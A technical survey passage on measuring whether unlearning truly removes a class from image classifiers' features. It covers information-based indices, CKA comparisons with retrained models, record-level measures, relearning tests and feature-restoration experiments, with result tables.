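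Information in the features matters in practice only to the extent that a given classifier can use it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues formalised this idea in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). They choose a set of classifiers, such as all linear ones, and find the lowest average log loss that any of them can reach with and without the features. Usable information is the difference between the two losses. Unlike mutual information, it can increase from one layer to the next, because a layer can rearrange the points so that a linear classifier separates them more easily.

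Log loss also captures differences that accuracy does not. Suppose two classifiers, each using a different set of features, both label 80% of a balanced set of images correctly. One is 80% sure of every answer, which corresponds to 0.19 nats of usable information in its features. The other is certain and correct on 60% of the images and guesses on the rest, which corresponds to 0.42 nats.

### The Information Difference Index

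Jeon and colleagues built their Information Difference Index (IDI) on an estimate of this kind. At each layer ℓ, they proceed as follows:

1. Label every image 1 if it belongs to the forget set and 0 if it belongs to the retain set.
2. Freeze the encoder up to layer ℓ and take the features z at that layer.
3. Keep the architecture of all later layers, reset their weights to random values, and add a linear layer that outputs d numbers. This network, f, is the reader.
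4. Create two trainable vectors of d numbers, g(0) and g(1), one for each label.
5. Train f and g to maximise an objective called InfoNCE, which rewards the reader when f(z) matches the vector of the correct label.

For a batch of K images, the objective is

L = (1/K) Σ_k log [ exp(f(z_k) · g(y_k)) / ( (1/K) Σ_j exp(f(z_k) · g(y_j)) ) ]

With only two labels, this is simpler than it looks. Let π₀ and π₁ be the shares of retain and forget images in the batch, and define

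q(y | z) = π_y exp(f(z) · g(y)) / ( π₀ exp(f(z) · g(0)) + π₁ exp(f(z) · g(1)) )

This is the probability that an ordinary two-class classifier would assign to label y. Substituting it into the objective gives

L = H(Y) − average of [ −log q(y_k | z_k) ]

The estimate is therefore the uncertainty about the label minus a classifier's log loss. This is the usable information when the reset layers serve as the classifier. Jeon and colleagues call it mutual information because the two would be equal if the search for a classifier covered every possible function. A search limited to one architecture and one training run gives a lower bound on mutual information.

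The reader also gets smaller with depth. At an early block of a ResNet, it includes most of the network, so it can learn from the forget labels to recognise airplanes almost on its own. At the last block, it includes very little of the network. Jeon and colleagues found that the estimates fall from early to late blocks. They attribute this to the information bottleneck principle, which holds that successive layers discard information, but the shrinking reader may also explain part of the fall. The estimates at early blocks also barely differed between the original and retrained models, so Jeon and colleagues use only the last few blocks.

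The next step is to add up the gaps between the unlearned model (u) and the retrained model (r), and divide the sum by the same sum for the original model (o):

IDI(u) = Σ_ℓ [ I(Z_ℓ⁽ᵘ⁾; Y) − I(Z_ℓ⁽ʳ⁾; Y) ] / Σ_ℓ [ I(Z_ℓ⁽ᵒ⁾; Y) − I(Z_ℓ⁽ʳ⁾; Y) ]

An IDI of 0 means that the unlearned model matches the retrained one in total, and an IDI of 1 means that it keeps the original's whole advantage. Consider an invented example with three layers and equally many forget and retain images:

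| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 | |
| Unlearned model | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.40 | |
| Retrained model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | |
| Original minus retrained | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Unlearned minus retrained | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The IDI is 0.25/0.53, or 0.47, so the unlearned model keeps about half of the advantage that training on the forget set provided.

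Adding the gaps can hide information that remains in one layer, because positive and negative gaps cancel. If the unlearned model's values were 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20, its gaps would be +0.10, 0 and −0.10, and its IDI would be zero even though its first layer held as much usable information as the original's. An auditor should therefore report the gap at each layer as well as the index. Like the ratio of probe scores, the index is also unstable when the original model has little advantage over the retrained one.

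### IDI results for standard methods

The table gives IDI values for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, averaged over five runs. Jeon and colleagues report the same values in their 2024 preprint and in the 2026 AAAI version, which adds the row for head distillation. They list "NegGrad+" as gradient ascent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, one class | ImageNet-1K, five classes |
|---|---|---|
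| Bad Teacher | 1.014 | 1.152 |
| Head distillation | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SalUn | 0.936 | 0.343 |
| Random Label | 0.830 | 1.002 |
| CF-5 | 0.675 | 0.701 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.671 | 0.102 |
| EU-5 | 0.528 | 0.183 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.334 | 0.328 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 0.293 | 0.239 |
| SCRUB | −0.056 | 0.517 |
| CF-10 | −0.060 | 0.608 |
| EU-10 | −0.349 | −0.051 |

Head distillation leaves the encoder unchanged, and its IDI of exactly 1 reflects this, whereas output measures did not. On CIFAR-10, every method in the table made the network misclassify at least 98% of the forget set, but their IDI values range from −0.349 to 1.014.

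The methods rank differently by IDI on ImageNet-1K than on CIFAR-10. SalUn drops from 0.936 to 0.343, while SCRUB rises from −0.056 to 0.517 and Random Label from 0.830 to 1.002. The architecture, the number of removed classes and the training settings all changed along with the dataset, so the cause is unclear, but a good IDI on CIFAR-10 does not predict a good one on a larger dataset. Output measures do not predict IDI either. On ImageNet-1K, Random Label left only 0.04% of the forget set correctly classified and SalUn left about 10%, yet SalUn's IDI is far lower. CF-5 came within a percentage point of the retrained model on the membership inference attack but had an IDI of 0.701.

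Some of the CIFAR-10 IDI values agree well with Gao and colleagues' linear probe results. SalUn kept 91% of the original model's excess under that probe and has an IDI of 0.936, and SCRUB is slightly below the retrained model on both measures. The measures disagree on NegGrad+, whose excess probe accuracy was −10.3 points but whose IDI is 0.334. Class information remaining at earlier layers, or in a form that a linear classifier cannot use, would explain the disagreement, but so could the different settings the two groups used to train their own models. Running both measures on the same NegGrad+ model would settle the question.

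A negative IDI can mean over-forgetting or just poor features. An untrained network scored −1.281 on CIFAR-10 and −2.955 on CIFAR-100, though it had no class information to remove. EU-10, which had the lowest IDI on both datasets, also had the lowest ImageNet-1K test accuracy, 65.78% compared with 75.88% for the retrained model. Part of its low IDI may therefore come from general damage to the features.

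Jeon and colleagues also compared the IDI with membership inference attacks that use a model's activations or gradients. On CIFAR-100, the activation attack identified 53% of the forgotten samples in each of the original, retrained and untrained models, so it did not distinguish between them. The IDI values for these models are 1, 0 and −2.955, respectively. The first two follow from the definition, so only the third is independent evidence that the IDI gives sensible results.

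Once the reference models exist, computing the index takes less than five minutes for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Jeon and colleagues found that the ranking of six methods stayed the same when they varied the ratio of forget to retain images. The standard deviations over five runs are small, at most 0.042, but they only reflect variation between unlearning runs. Computing the IDI of a held-out retrained model could show how much the index depends on the choice of reference.

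The estimates use training images, so part of the gap may come from traces of individual images, as with a probe scored on the forget set. Training the reader on half of a held-out set and computing its log loss on the other half would avoid this. It would also prevent a large reader from scoring well by memorising its labels.

### Similarity to retrained models

A stricter test is whether the unlearned model's features resemble those of a retrained model, regardless of what a classifier can do with them. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures this by comparing the similarities between images in one network with those in the other. The features cannot be compared number by number because two networks that start from different random weights encode the same patterns in different coordinates.

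Run the same n images through two models, and collect the features in matrices X and Y with one row per image. Subtract the average from each column. Then XXᵀ is an n × n table that holds the inner product of every pair of images under the first model, and YYᵀ is the same table under the second. Linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / ( ‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖ )

where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies two tables entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖ ‖ is the corresponding length. The value is 1 when the two tables are proportional, and rotating all the features or multiplying them by a constant does not change it. With a single feature, CKA is the squared correlation. Three images with feature values −1, 0 and 1 in one model and −2, 0 and 2 in another have a CKA of 1. If the second model's values were −1, 2 and −1, the CKA would be 0.

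Yong and colleagues computed forget-set CKA from forget-set images alone and retain-set CKA from retain-set images alone. CKA centres the features by subtracting their average, a step their formula leaves implicit. This removes the position of the forget class, so forget-set CKA compares only how the class's images lie relative to one another. In the null-space construction described earlier, every forget-set image moves by the same vector z₀, so both CKA values stay at exactly 1, even if z₀ is long enough for a linear probe to separate the class perfectly.

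A second measure compares how unlearning and retraining change the position of the forget set's average features. Subtracting the original model's average from the unlearned model's gives one mean shift, and subtracting it from the retrained model's gives another. The cosine of the angle between these shifts is 1 if unlearning moved the class in the same direction as retraining. Yong and colleagues also compute it for the retain set.

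Unlike CKA, this cosine requires the networks being compared to share a coordinate system. Yong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models all started from the same CIFAR-100 weights, which probably kept their coordinates similar. A difference of averages has no clear meaning between networks that start from unrelated random weights. Their directional results for a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 are less reliable because those networks did not start from pretrained weights.

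### The calibrated audit

Two retrained models do not have a CKA of 1 with each other, so Yong and colleagues compared all 45 pairs of their ten retrained CIFAR-10 models to measure how similar they normally are. They resampled the ten models 10,000 times, built a reference interval from the pairs, and counted how often the audited model fell outside it. A share of at least 95% counts as a detected difference, at most 5% as no detected difference, and anything between as inconclusive.

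The rule is designed only to show when a model is inconsistent with retraining, which it does when a value falls outside the interval. A value inside the interval does not prove that the model has forgotten anything.

| Model | Forget-set CKA | Retain-set CKA | Forget-set direction | Retain-set direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference interval | 0.777 to 0.836 | 0.914 to 0.936 | 0.934 to 0.960 | 0.439 to 0.654 |
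| Held-out retrained model | 0.800 | 0.926 | 0.956 | 0.543 |
| Original | 0.580 | 0.916 | – | – |
| POUR-D | 0.630 | 0.891 | 0.849 | 0.064 |
| POUR-P | 0.627 | 0.915 | 0.816 | 0.401 |
| SSD | 0.603 | 0.897 | 0.884 | −0.336 |
| SCRUB | 0.517 | 0.819 | 0.925 | −0.280 |
| Boundary Shrink | 0.443 | 0.750 | 0.884 | −0.281 |
| Amnesiac | 0.087 | 0.786 | 0.767 | 0.278 |
| UNSIR | 0.017 | 0.044 | 0.703 | 0.144 |

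The audit detected a difference for all seven methods on both forget-set measures. Six of the methods also failed both retain-set measures, while the results for POUR-P on those two were inconclusive.

The held-out retrained model, which serves as a control, passed three of these four measures but was inconclusive on forget-set direction, where it fell outside the interval in 18% of the resamples. One control is too few to establish how often the audit would wrongly flag a retrained model. Leaving out each of the ten reference models in turn would provide ten more controls without further training.

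Four of the seven methods (SCRUB, Boundary Shrink, Amnesiac and UNSIR) have a lower forget-set CKA than the original model, so by this measure they moved the forget class's features further from the retrained model's. A low CKA therefore doesn't measure how much class information remains. UNSIR's CKA of 0.017 reflects its damage to the whole network.

The contrast is clearest for SCRUB, whose forget probe accuracy is within a point of the retrained model's but whose forget-set CKA of 0.517 is far below the interval. Its features arrange the airplanes differently from the retrained model's, but the difference does not make the class easier to decode. The two POUR methods and SSD show the opposite pattern, with the highest forget-set CKA of the seven but forget probe accuracies 25 to 38 points above the retrained model's. A model that fails the CKA test is distinguishable from a retrained one,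 but only a decoding test can show that it retains extra class information.

The retain-set directions call for more caution because retraining changes the average features of the retain classes for reasons that have little to do with the forget class. Even between retrained models, these directions are only moderately similar, with cosines of 0.44 to 0.65. Negative values such as SCRUB's −0.280 are still clearly outside this range. SCRUB also moved the retain-set average 4.6 times as far as retraining did, and UNSIR moved it 7.3 times as far. On the forget set, SCRUB's shift was about the same size as retraining's.

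### Where the differences lie

Yong and colleagues also tested whether the remaining differences are spread evenly over the feature space. They split each feature vector into the part that lies along the forget set's retraining shift and the part at right angles to it, then computed forget-set CKA for each. The part along the shift had the lower CKA for every method. A single direction might have a low CKA by chance, so they repeated the calculation with 100 random directions and with the 45 directions between pairs of retrained models.

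The original model, POUR-P and POUR-D had lower CKA values than both sets of controls along the retraining shift, and higher values than both at right angles to it. The difference between these three models and the retrained one is therefore concentrated along the shift, where one would expect a trace of the class. The results for the other methods are weaker evidence that the mismatch is structured. SCRUB's difference along the shift was no more unusual than along random directions, and Amnesiac and UNSIR had CKA values below 0.1 both along the shift and at right angles to it.

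Looking at more layers added little in this experiment. In the first three of the four blocks, even the original model had a CKA of about 0.9 with a held-out retrained model. Only Boundary Shrink and UNSIR stood out in those blocks, while the other methods differed clearly only at the last block. This agrees with Jeon and colleagues' estimates for early blocks and suggests that little of the information about airplanes in early layers is residual class information.

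SVCCA, an older similarity measure that compares the main directions of variation in two sets of features, showed a similar pattern across layers but was a less sensitive test. In the last two blocks, the held-out retrained model scored lower on SVCCA than on CKA, which made the unlearned models look closer to retraining than under CKA.

The calibration covers only a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with one forget class. For larger datasets and other architectures, Yong and colleagues used a single retrained reference and describe the results as qualitative. In some of these settings, SCRUB did not achieve output forgetting. It still classified 67.77% of the forget set correctly with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, and 26.50% with a ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet. These accuracies and the change in SCRUB's IDI on ImageNet-1K suggest that its good probe result on CIFAR-10 may not hold on harder tasks.

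### Measures for individual records

CKA gives one number for a whole set of images, which is unhelpful when a person asks whether one record is gone. Cosma and Finke (2026), in *RULER*, propose measures that start from individual records. They scale each feature vector to length one and use the cosine between two vectors as their similarity. Let s(x) be the similarity between the features of record x in the unlearned model and in the retrained model. Their main measure is

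M₂ = mean of s(x) over the forget set − median of s(x) over the retain set

A value of zero means forgotten records are as close to their retrained positions as retained records are. A negative value means forgotten records are further away, which Cosma and Finke interpret as residual memorisation. The first term alone is M₁, and M₃ is the change in M₁ from before unlearning to after.

M₄ needs no retrained model. For each forget record, it finds the most similar retain record within the unlearned model. The forget record's rank is the share of retain records that are no more similar to their own nearest neighbour in the retain set than the forget record is to its match. A rank of 0.50 is typical. Cosma and Finke take higher ranks as a sign of memorisation and lower ones as a sign that unlearning pushed the record too far away.

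The main experiments used a small network with 128 features and ten tabular datasets, including records of income, credit and heart disease. Gradient ascent, NegGrad+, fine-tuning and SCRUB each removed a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the records. On average, all four methods passed the output tests, with membership inference scores between 48.6% and 53.9%, where guessing gives 50%. M₂ was negative in all 12 combinations of method and fraction, and statistically significant in ten. But the residuals were tiny, from −0.0008 to −0.0047 on a scale where identical directions score 1. Bad Teacher, a fifth method, gave similar values.

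These results are sensitive to details of the calculation. When Cosma and Finke used the mean of the retain records instead of the median, only three of the 12 results remained significant and five changed sign. When they trained in small batches, which is how nearly all image classifiers are trained, M₂ became positive for three of the four methods. M₂ also requires the original and retrained models to start from the same random weights, because cosine similarity depends on the coordinates.

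Cosma and Finke write that they do not demonstrate an exploitable risk for a black-box classifier on such data. This does not rule out a risk, but it helps in judging how much the size of the residuals matters. They expect more risk where outsiders can see the features, for example through an interface that returns them.

Neither measure transfers directly to class unlearning. M₂ assumes that forgotten and retained records are equally stable under retraining, which is probably false for a whole class. Two of Yong and colleagues' retrained models typically have a CKA of about 0.80 on the forget set and 0.93 on the retain set, so M₂ might be negative even between two perfectly retrained models. The auditor would have to measure M₂ between retrained models and use that as the baseline.

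M₄ has a more serious problem. Suppose the original model places each class in its own tight cluster. A forget-class image then has no close neighbour among the retain images, while every retain image has many from its own class, so M₄ is near zero. Cosma and Finke would interpret this as the class having been pushed too far away, even though no unlearning has taken place. In class unlearning, a near-zero M₄ can therefore mean that the class is still intact.

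The retrained model's M₄ is needed for comparison in other settings too. On the ten datasets, retrained models had about the same M₄ as unlearned ones, so deviations from 0.50 came mostly from the data. In a face experiment closer to class unlearning, a ResNet-18 learned to classify gender, and the forget set contained all images of certain people. M₄ before unlearning was 0.94 when those images made up 1% of the data. Cosma and Finke attribute this to the network memorising those people's identities. It could also arise if their faces lie near the centre of one gender's cluster. A network trained without their images would help to decide between the two explanations.

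### Transfer and other feature scores

Most of the evidence so far comes from small datasets. In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) argue that relying on small datasets and model outputs can create a false sense of security, and they evaluate features at a larger scale. They also propose a test in which the forget classes resemble the classes of a later task. For example, an auditor could remove dog breeds from an ImageNet model, then use the unlearned model's encoder to classify the breeds in a separate pet dataset. If it classifies them as well as the original encoder does, the features that distinguish breeds are probably still there.

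This test matters in practice because people often reuse encoders for new tasks. Kim and colleagues want the features to diverge considerably from the original model's in this setting. UNSIR's results show that divergence alone is not evidence of correct unlearning, so the right comparison is again the retrained encoder's score on the same task.

Two other scores address the same gap. *ESC* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) proposes the knowledge retention score to assess what remains in feature space rather than in the outputs. *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment* (Seo, Kim and Han, 2024) introduces dimensional alignment, which measures how well the main directions of variation in the forget set's features line up with those of the retain set. High alignment means that the forget class no longer has feature directions of its own, but the class may still be decodable,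 because two groups can vary along the same directions and have different averages.

### Choosing a measure

A linear probe at the last layer is enough when it shows a clear excess of class information. When it does not, the natural next step is IDI or a nonlinear probe at the last few layers, because both still measure decodability. Testing a claim that the model matches retraining requires CKA and several retrained models. If no retrained model is available, M₄ and dimensional alignment can describe the features but cannot show what they would look like if the model had been trained without the forget set.

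| Measure | Needs | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labelled images and retrained models | Extra class information that a linear classifier can use at one layer | Nonlinear information and other layers |
| IDI | Labelled images, the original model, a retrained model and a new reader for each layer | Extra class information that a larger classifier can use at several layers | Gaps of opposite sign that cancel out, and how few images an outsider would need |
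| Forget-set CKA | The same images run through about ten retrained models | An arrangement of the forget class unlike that after retraining | The position of the class, and whether the difference helps to decode it |
| Direction of the mean shift | The original model and retrained models with the same pretrained starting weights | Movement of the class average in a different direction from retraining | Changes around the average |
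| M₂ | A retrained model with the same random starting weights, trained without small batches | Small displacements of forgotten records | Whether the displacement reveals anything, and what baseline suits a whole class |
| M₄ | The unlearned model and both data sets | Forgotten records unusually close to or far from retained ones | The value that a retrained model would have |
| Transfer to similar classes | A related dataset and a retrained encoder | Features that remain useful for related tasks | Class information that the related task does not use |
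| Dimensional alignment | Features of the forget and retain sets | Feature directions that only the forget class uses | Classes that differ along shared directions |

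## Testing whether the class can be restored

Besides probing its features, someone who has a model's weights can try to make it predict the forget class again by training it briefly, rewriting part of its head or editing its activations. Success produces a working classifier, which is more concrete than a probe score but harder to interpret, because the outcome depends on how much unlearning changed the head as well as on what the features contain. These tests need the same control as a probe, a model retrained without the class, because that model can learn the class too.

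### Relearning from five images

A relearning test trains the unlearned model briefly on forget-class images and measures how fast its accuracy on that class recovers. Golatkar and colleagues did this in 2019 with the forgotten data. Yong and colleagues took ResNet-18 models that no longer predicted the CIFAR-10 airplane class, fine-tuned them on only five airplane images, and counted the epochs until accuracy on airplane test images reached 90%.

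| Model | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Retain test accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 35.89–57.71% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79.07–82.63% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 76.79–78.01% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

Most of the retrained models learned to recognise airplanes from five images, although they had never trained on the forget set. Relearning is therefore evidence that class information survived unlearning only if the unlearned model relearns faster than the retrained ones, or with less loss of performance on the other classes.

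SSD meets both conditions. All three of its runs were faster than all ten retrained models. If the runs were independent and SSD were no different from retraining, this would happen by chance 1 time in 286. SSD also kept about 80% retain accuracy, while the retrained models fell to between 36% and 58%. Two of POUR-D's three runs were faster still, but the third never reached the threshold. Among the 13 POUR-D and retrained runs, the two fastest would both belong to POUR-D by chance about 4% of the time.

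SCRUB has the worst result by number of epochs, but its four or five epochs are not evidence that airplanes became recognisable again, because its retain accuracy had fallen to zero by then. A model that labels every image "airplane" has 100% forget accuracy and 0% retain accuracy, and SCRUB's result is close to that. Training on five images with the same label can bring any classifier to this state, whatever its features contain, because the training does not penalise mislabelling images from the other classes.

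An auditor can avoid this problem by adding retain-class images to the fine-tuning data, or by counting a run as successful only if retain accuracy stays above a set minimum. The auditor should also fix the epoch limit in advance and include failed runs. The range of 44 to 48 epochs covers only the seven retrained models that succeeded, so it somewhat understates how long a typical retrained model takes.

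### Why probing and relearning disagree

On Yong and colleagues' linear probe, Amnesiac scored about 30 points above the retrained model but never relearned the class. SCRUB scored within a point of the retrained model but reached the relearning threshold first. SSD and POUR-D had the same forget probe accuracy, 70.24%, but POUR-D needed roughly half as many epochs to relearn the class.

SCRUB's zero retain accuracy explains its part of the disagreement between the probe and the relearning test. Amnesiac's result has several possible explanations. The probe trained on 5,000 airplane images and the relearning test on only five, so the features may separate airplanes in a way that takes more than five examples to detect. The probe was also scored on its own training images, while the relearning test was scored on new ones. Finally, the probe starts with a new head, while relearning starts with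 one that unlearning has trained not to predict the class.

The old head can greatly affect how long relearning takes. Suppose an operator hides a class by lowering its bias by 10, and each step of relearning raises the class's score by 0.5. Undoing the shift takes 20 steps. If the operator lowers the bias by 100 instead, it takes 200 steps, although the features are the same in both cases and a probe would be equally accurate. Relearning can therefore be slow just because the method suppressed the class strongly.

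The scale of the features matters as well. One gradient step on a forget-class image with features h changes the class's weight vector by

Δw_k = η (1 − p_k) h

where η is the learning rate and p_k is the probability that the model assigns to the class. The image's score for that class then rises by η(1 − p_k)‖h‖². If unlearning doubles the length of every feature vector, the score rises four times as fast, even though the classes are no easier to tell apart.

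Two more runs would help explain a disagreement like Amnesiac's. The first would train a probe on the same five images, to test whether five examples are too few. The second would reset the head of both the unlearned and the retrained model before relearning, to remove the effect of the suppressed head. If Amnesiac then recovered faster than the retrained models, the suppressed head would have caused its failure in the original test.

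### Writing the class back into the head

In *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, one epoch of fine-tuning on a few forget-class images did little to restore the class in most of the unlearned image classifiers. Boundary Shrink was a partial exception, but its recovery came with a large loss of general accuracy. The same classifiers were vulnerable to an attack that needs no gradient steps, so failed relearning is not proof of removal.

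The attack uses the few-image prototype p described earlier. As in the nearest-mean rule, p gives the forget class the weights 2p and the bias −‖p‖². The attacker then mixes these with the values already in the unlearned head:

w_k* = α · 2p + (1 − α) w_k
b_k* = −α‖p‖² + (1 − α) b_k

Setting α to 0 leaves the head unchanged, and setting it to 1 replaces the row completely. The mixing is necessary because the other classes keep their old rows, and their scores may be on a different scale from the new row's. If the new row's scores are too large, the model also assigns retain-class images to the forget class. Ha, Park and Yoon chose α so that retain accuracy fell by no more than 1%. An attacker doing the same would also need some labelled images of the retain classes.

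Dehghani and colleagues ran this attack with five images on ResNet-18 models for all ten CIFAR-10 classes. Average forget accuracy rose to 75.94% for DELETE, 70.86% for Bad Teacher, and between 41% and 45% for SalUn and Random Label. It reached 10.51% for the retrained model, 4.76% for fine-tuning and 1.39% for SCRUB. Five images restored far more accuracy in DELETE and Bad Teacher than in the retrained model, which is evidence that both methods leave residual class information. The attack is also a stricter test than a probe, because the restored class has to compete with the existing rows for the other classes, which have not been retrained to accommodate it.

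### Relearning without any images

Because labelled forget-class images might themselves create the region that a test appears to find, Dehghani and colleagues designed a test that trains on no images at all, the Source-Free Relearning Audit. The auditor needs the weights of the unlearned model and has to know which class it is supposed to have forgotten, but does not need the original model. The audit works as follows:

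1. Draw random vectors from a standard normal distribution and feed them straight into the head, as if they were features.
2. Group the vectors by the retain class that the head predicts, and continue until each class has a large pool (500,000 vectors for CIFAR-10).
3. From each pool, keep the 500 vectors that the head classifies most confidently, with the predicted class as their label.
4. From the same pool, keep the 500 least confident vectors and label them as the forget class.
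5. Freeze the encoder, train the head on both groups, and measure its accuracy on real test images.

If the operator has deleted the forget class's row from the head, the auditor can add a random one. For one CIFAR-10 class, using a random row instead of the model's own barely changed Bad Teacher's forget accuracy after the audit, which went from 98.7% to 98.8%. SCRUB's fell from 35.9% to 17.3%, while the retrained model's rose from 37.7% to 48.8%.

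Dehghani and colleagues use a held-out validation set to decide when to stop training and which version of the head to keep, but they do not say where the set comes from. If it contains real images, the selection uses information that someone with only the weights would not have, and such a person might not be able to match these results.

### The relearning score

Dehghani and colleagues combine the recovery of the forget class and the damage to the retain classes in one score. Let A_f and A_r be forget and retain test accuracy as fractions, with "un" for the unlearned model and "re" for the relearned one. Then

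R_f = max(0, A_f(re) − A_f(un))
R_r = 1 − max(0, A_r(un) − A_r(re))
RS = 2 R_f R_r / (R_f + R_r)

The relearning score RS is the harmonic mean of R_f and R_r, so it is low if either is low. If forget accuracy rises from 0 to 80% and retain accuracy falls by 10 points, R_f is 0.8, R_r is 0.9 and RS is 0.85. A model that relearns the class by assigning every image to it has an R_r close to zero, so SCRUB's apparent recovery from five images would get a very low score.

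However, a moderate loss of retain accuracy hardly affects the score, even though on a dataset with many classes it can involve more images than the forget class contains. On CIFAR-100, the audit raised Bad Teacher's average forget accuracy from 0 to 97.10%, or about 97 of 100 test images. Retain accuracy fell from 79.80% to 73.74%, a loss of about 600 of 9,900 images. If the new head assigned those 600 images to the forget class, only about one in seven images given that label would belong to it. The score for such a result is still about 0.95.

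Dehghani and colleagues therefore report retain accuracy alongside the score, and suggest comparing models at the same drop in retain accuracy, such as 5 points. On large datasets, a false positive rate would be even more informative.

ΔRS is the unlearned model's RS minus the RS of a model retrained without the same class, and is the counterpart of excess probe accuracy. If RS is high but ΔRS is near zero, the class is easy to learn from general features, so the high RS is not evidence that the model retains information from the forget set.

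### Results of the source-free audit

The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Forget accuracies are averages over the ten classes. The last two columns are averages of the scores that Dehghani and colleagues list for each class.

| Model | Forget accuracy before | Forget accuracy after | Average RS | Average ΔRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DELETE | 0.00 | 95.19 | 0.96 | +0.48 |
| Bad Teacher | 1.13 | 96.24 | 0.95 | +0.47 |
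| SalUn | 8.41 | 80.92 | 0.82 | +0.35 |
| Random Label | 12.84 | 71.57 | 0.74 | +0.26 |
| NegGrad | 7.52 | 56.76 | 0.66 | +0.18 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 33.18 | 0.49 | +0.01 |
| Retrained | 0.00 | 32.72 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.00 | 31.98 | 0.47 | −0.01 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.01 | 23.07 | 0.37 | −0.11 |

In their main comparison, Dehghani and colleagues report the highest ΔRS among the ten classes instead of the average. The highest values, +0.12 for SCRUB and +0.11 for NegGrad+, are weak evidence that these methods retain class information, because the retrained model's own score ranges from 0.22 to 0.69 across the classes. With that much variation, the largest of ten differences would probably be positive even for a second retrained model. The averages give no sign that SCRUB, fine-tuning or NegGrad+ left the class easier to relearn than retraining does.

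These averages agree fairly well with the excess probe accuracies from Gao and colleagues' experiments. On both measures, SalUn and Random Label are well above the retrained model, SCRUB is about level with it and NegGrad+ is below it. Fine-tuning is the exception, with a clear excess under the probe but none here. This may be because the models differed, since Gao and colleagues' fine-tuned network still recognised nearly half of the forget-class images, while Dehghani and colleagues' recognised none.

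The pattern does not hold on larger datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, the audit restored an average forget accuracy of 39.40% in the retrained ResNet-18. Of the ten unlearning methods, only Random Label (49.60%) and Bad Teacher (44.20%) exceeded that. For a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on the same dataset, even the retrained model recovered to 84.60%, presumably because of pretrained weights.

A score of zero does not prove removal either. When Dehghani and colleagues used DELETE to remove five CIFAR-100 classes together, the audit recovered nothing, but five-image prototypes restored 39.00% forget accuracy in the same model. They consider the audit fragile when there are several forget classes, because the auditor has to guess which synthetic vectors stand for which class.

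### What the synthetic vectors detect

It is surprising that random vectors can restore a class at all. Dehghani and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on one gradient step. Let s be a synthetic vector labelled as forget class k, and let z be the features of a real forget-class image. The step changes the gap between the image's scores for class k and retain class j by

η · average of [ (1 − p_k(s) + p_j(s)) s · z ]

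The sum of the bracketed probabilities is never negative, so the gap grows if the synthetic vectors point, on average, to the same side as the real features. Dehghani and colleagues simplify this by treating the probabilities as a constant, so only the angle between the average synthetic vector and the average real one matters.

Their measurements show that this is not the main reason for the recovery. For Bad Teacher, the two averages point in slightly opposite directions for all ten CIFAR-10 classes, yet its scores range from 0.79 to 0.98. They present the condition as sufficient but not necessary, and it covers only one step. The results therefore do not contradict the condition, but it does not explain the high scores.

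Another of their measurements suggests a simpler explanation. Bad Teacher's model gives its predicted class an average probability of 96.3% on retain-class images that it classifies correctly, but only 26.1% on forget-class images that it assigns to a retain class. The audit labels low-confidence vectors as the forget class, so the head may simply learn to give that label whenever confidence is low. A linear head can only approximate this rule, but with a gap this wide, an approximation could be enough. Bad Teacher creates the gap by training the model to imitate an untrained network on the forget set.

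If this explanation is right, the restored class is closer to "none of the above" than to "airplane". An auditor can check by giving the relearned model images from classes it has never trained on, such as the flowers and furniture in CIFAR-100. If it classifies most of them as airplanes, the audit is detecting unfamiliar images in general. The explanation would also account for the retrained model's average forget accuracy of 32.72%, because a network is often less confident about images from a class it was not trained on.

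Unfamiliarity would still be informative about the unlearned model, because it separates the forget class from the retain classes. But it would not show that the features identify airplanes in particular. Dehghani and colleagues claim only that the features can support separating the class again. They do not claim to recover the forget set or to show that the model memorised it.

### Restoring features with a sparse autoencoder

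In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) edit a model's activations without changing its weights. They took a ViT-B/16 pretrained on the large ImageNet-21K dataset, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, and applied 12 procedures to remove the bird class. They count retraining, which started from the same pretrained weights, as one of the 12.

Jang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts an activation vector into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the vector from the list. Each position in the list is a unit, and a unit often responds to something recognisable, such as one class. They chose the 20 units whose activity best predicted that an image showed a bird. Switching these units off lowered the original model's accuracy on birds by 95 to 99 percentage points and changed its accuracy on the other classes by less than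 1 point, so the units matter for recognising birds.

To test an unlearned model, they run the same bird image through the original and unlearned models up to a given layer. Let o_j be the activity of bird unit j in the original model and u_j its activity in the unlearned one. They replace u_j with

u_j + α (o_j − u_j), with α = 10

then reconstruct the activations and pass them through the remaining layers of the unlearned model. If the model now predicts "bird", they conclude that unlearning had only suppressed the class. If it does not, they regard the class information as deleted. The table gives accuracy on birds in percent.

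| Model | Before | Restored at layer 8 | Restored at layer 9 | Restored at layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Label | 0.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| SCRUB | 6.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Retrained from ImageNet-21K weights | 0.00 | 95.70 | 99.60 | 99.40 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 0.00 | 97.60 | 99.10 | 99.40 |
| SalUn | 0.00 | 63.30 | 72.80 | 96.30 |
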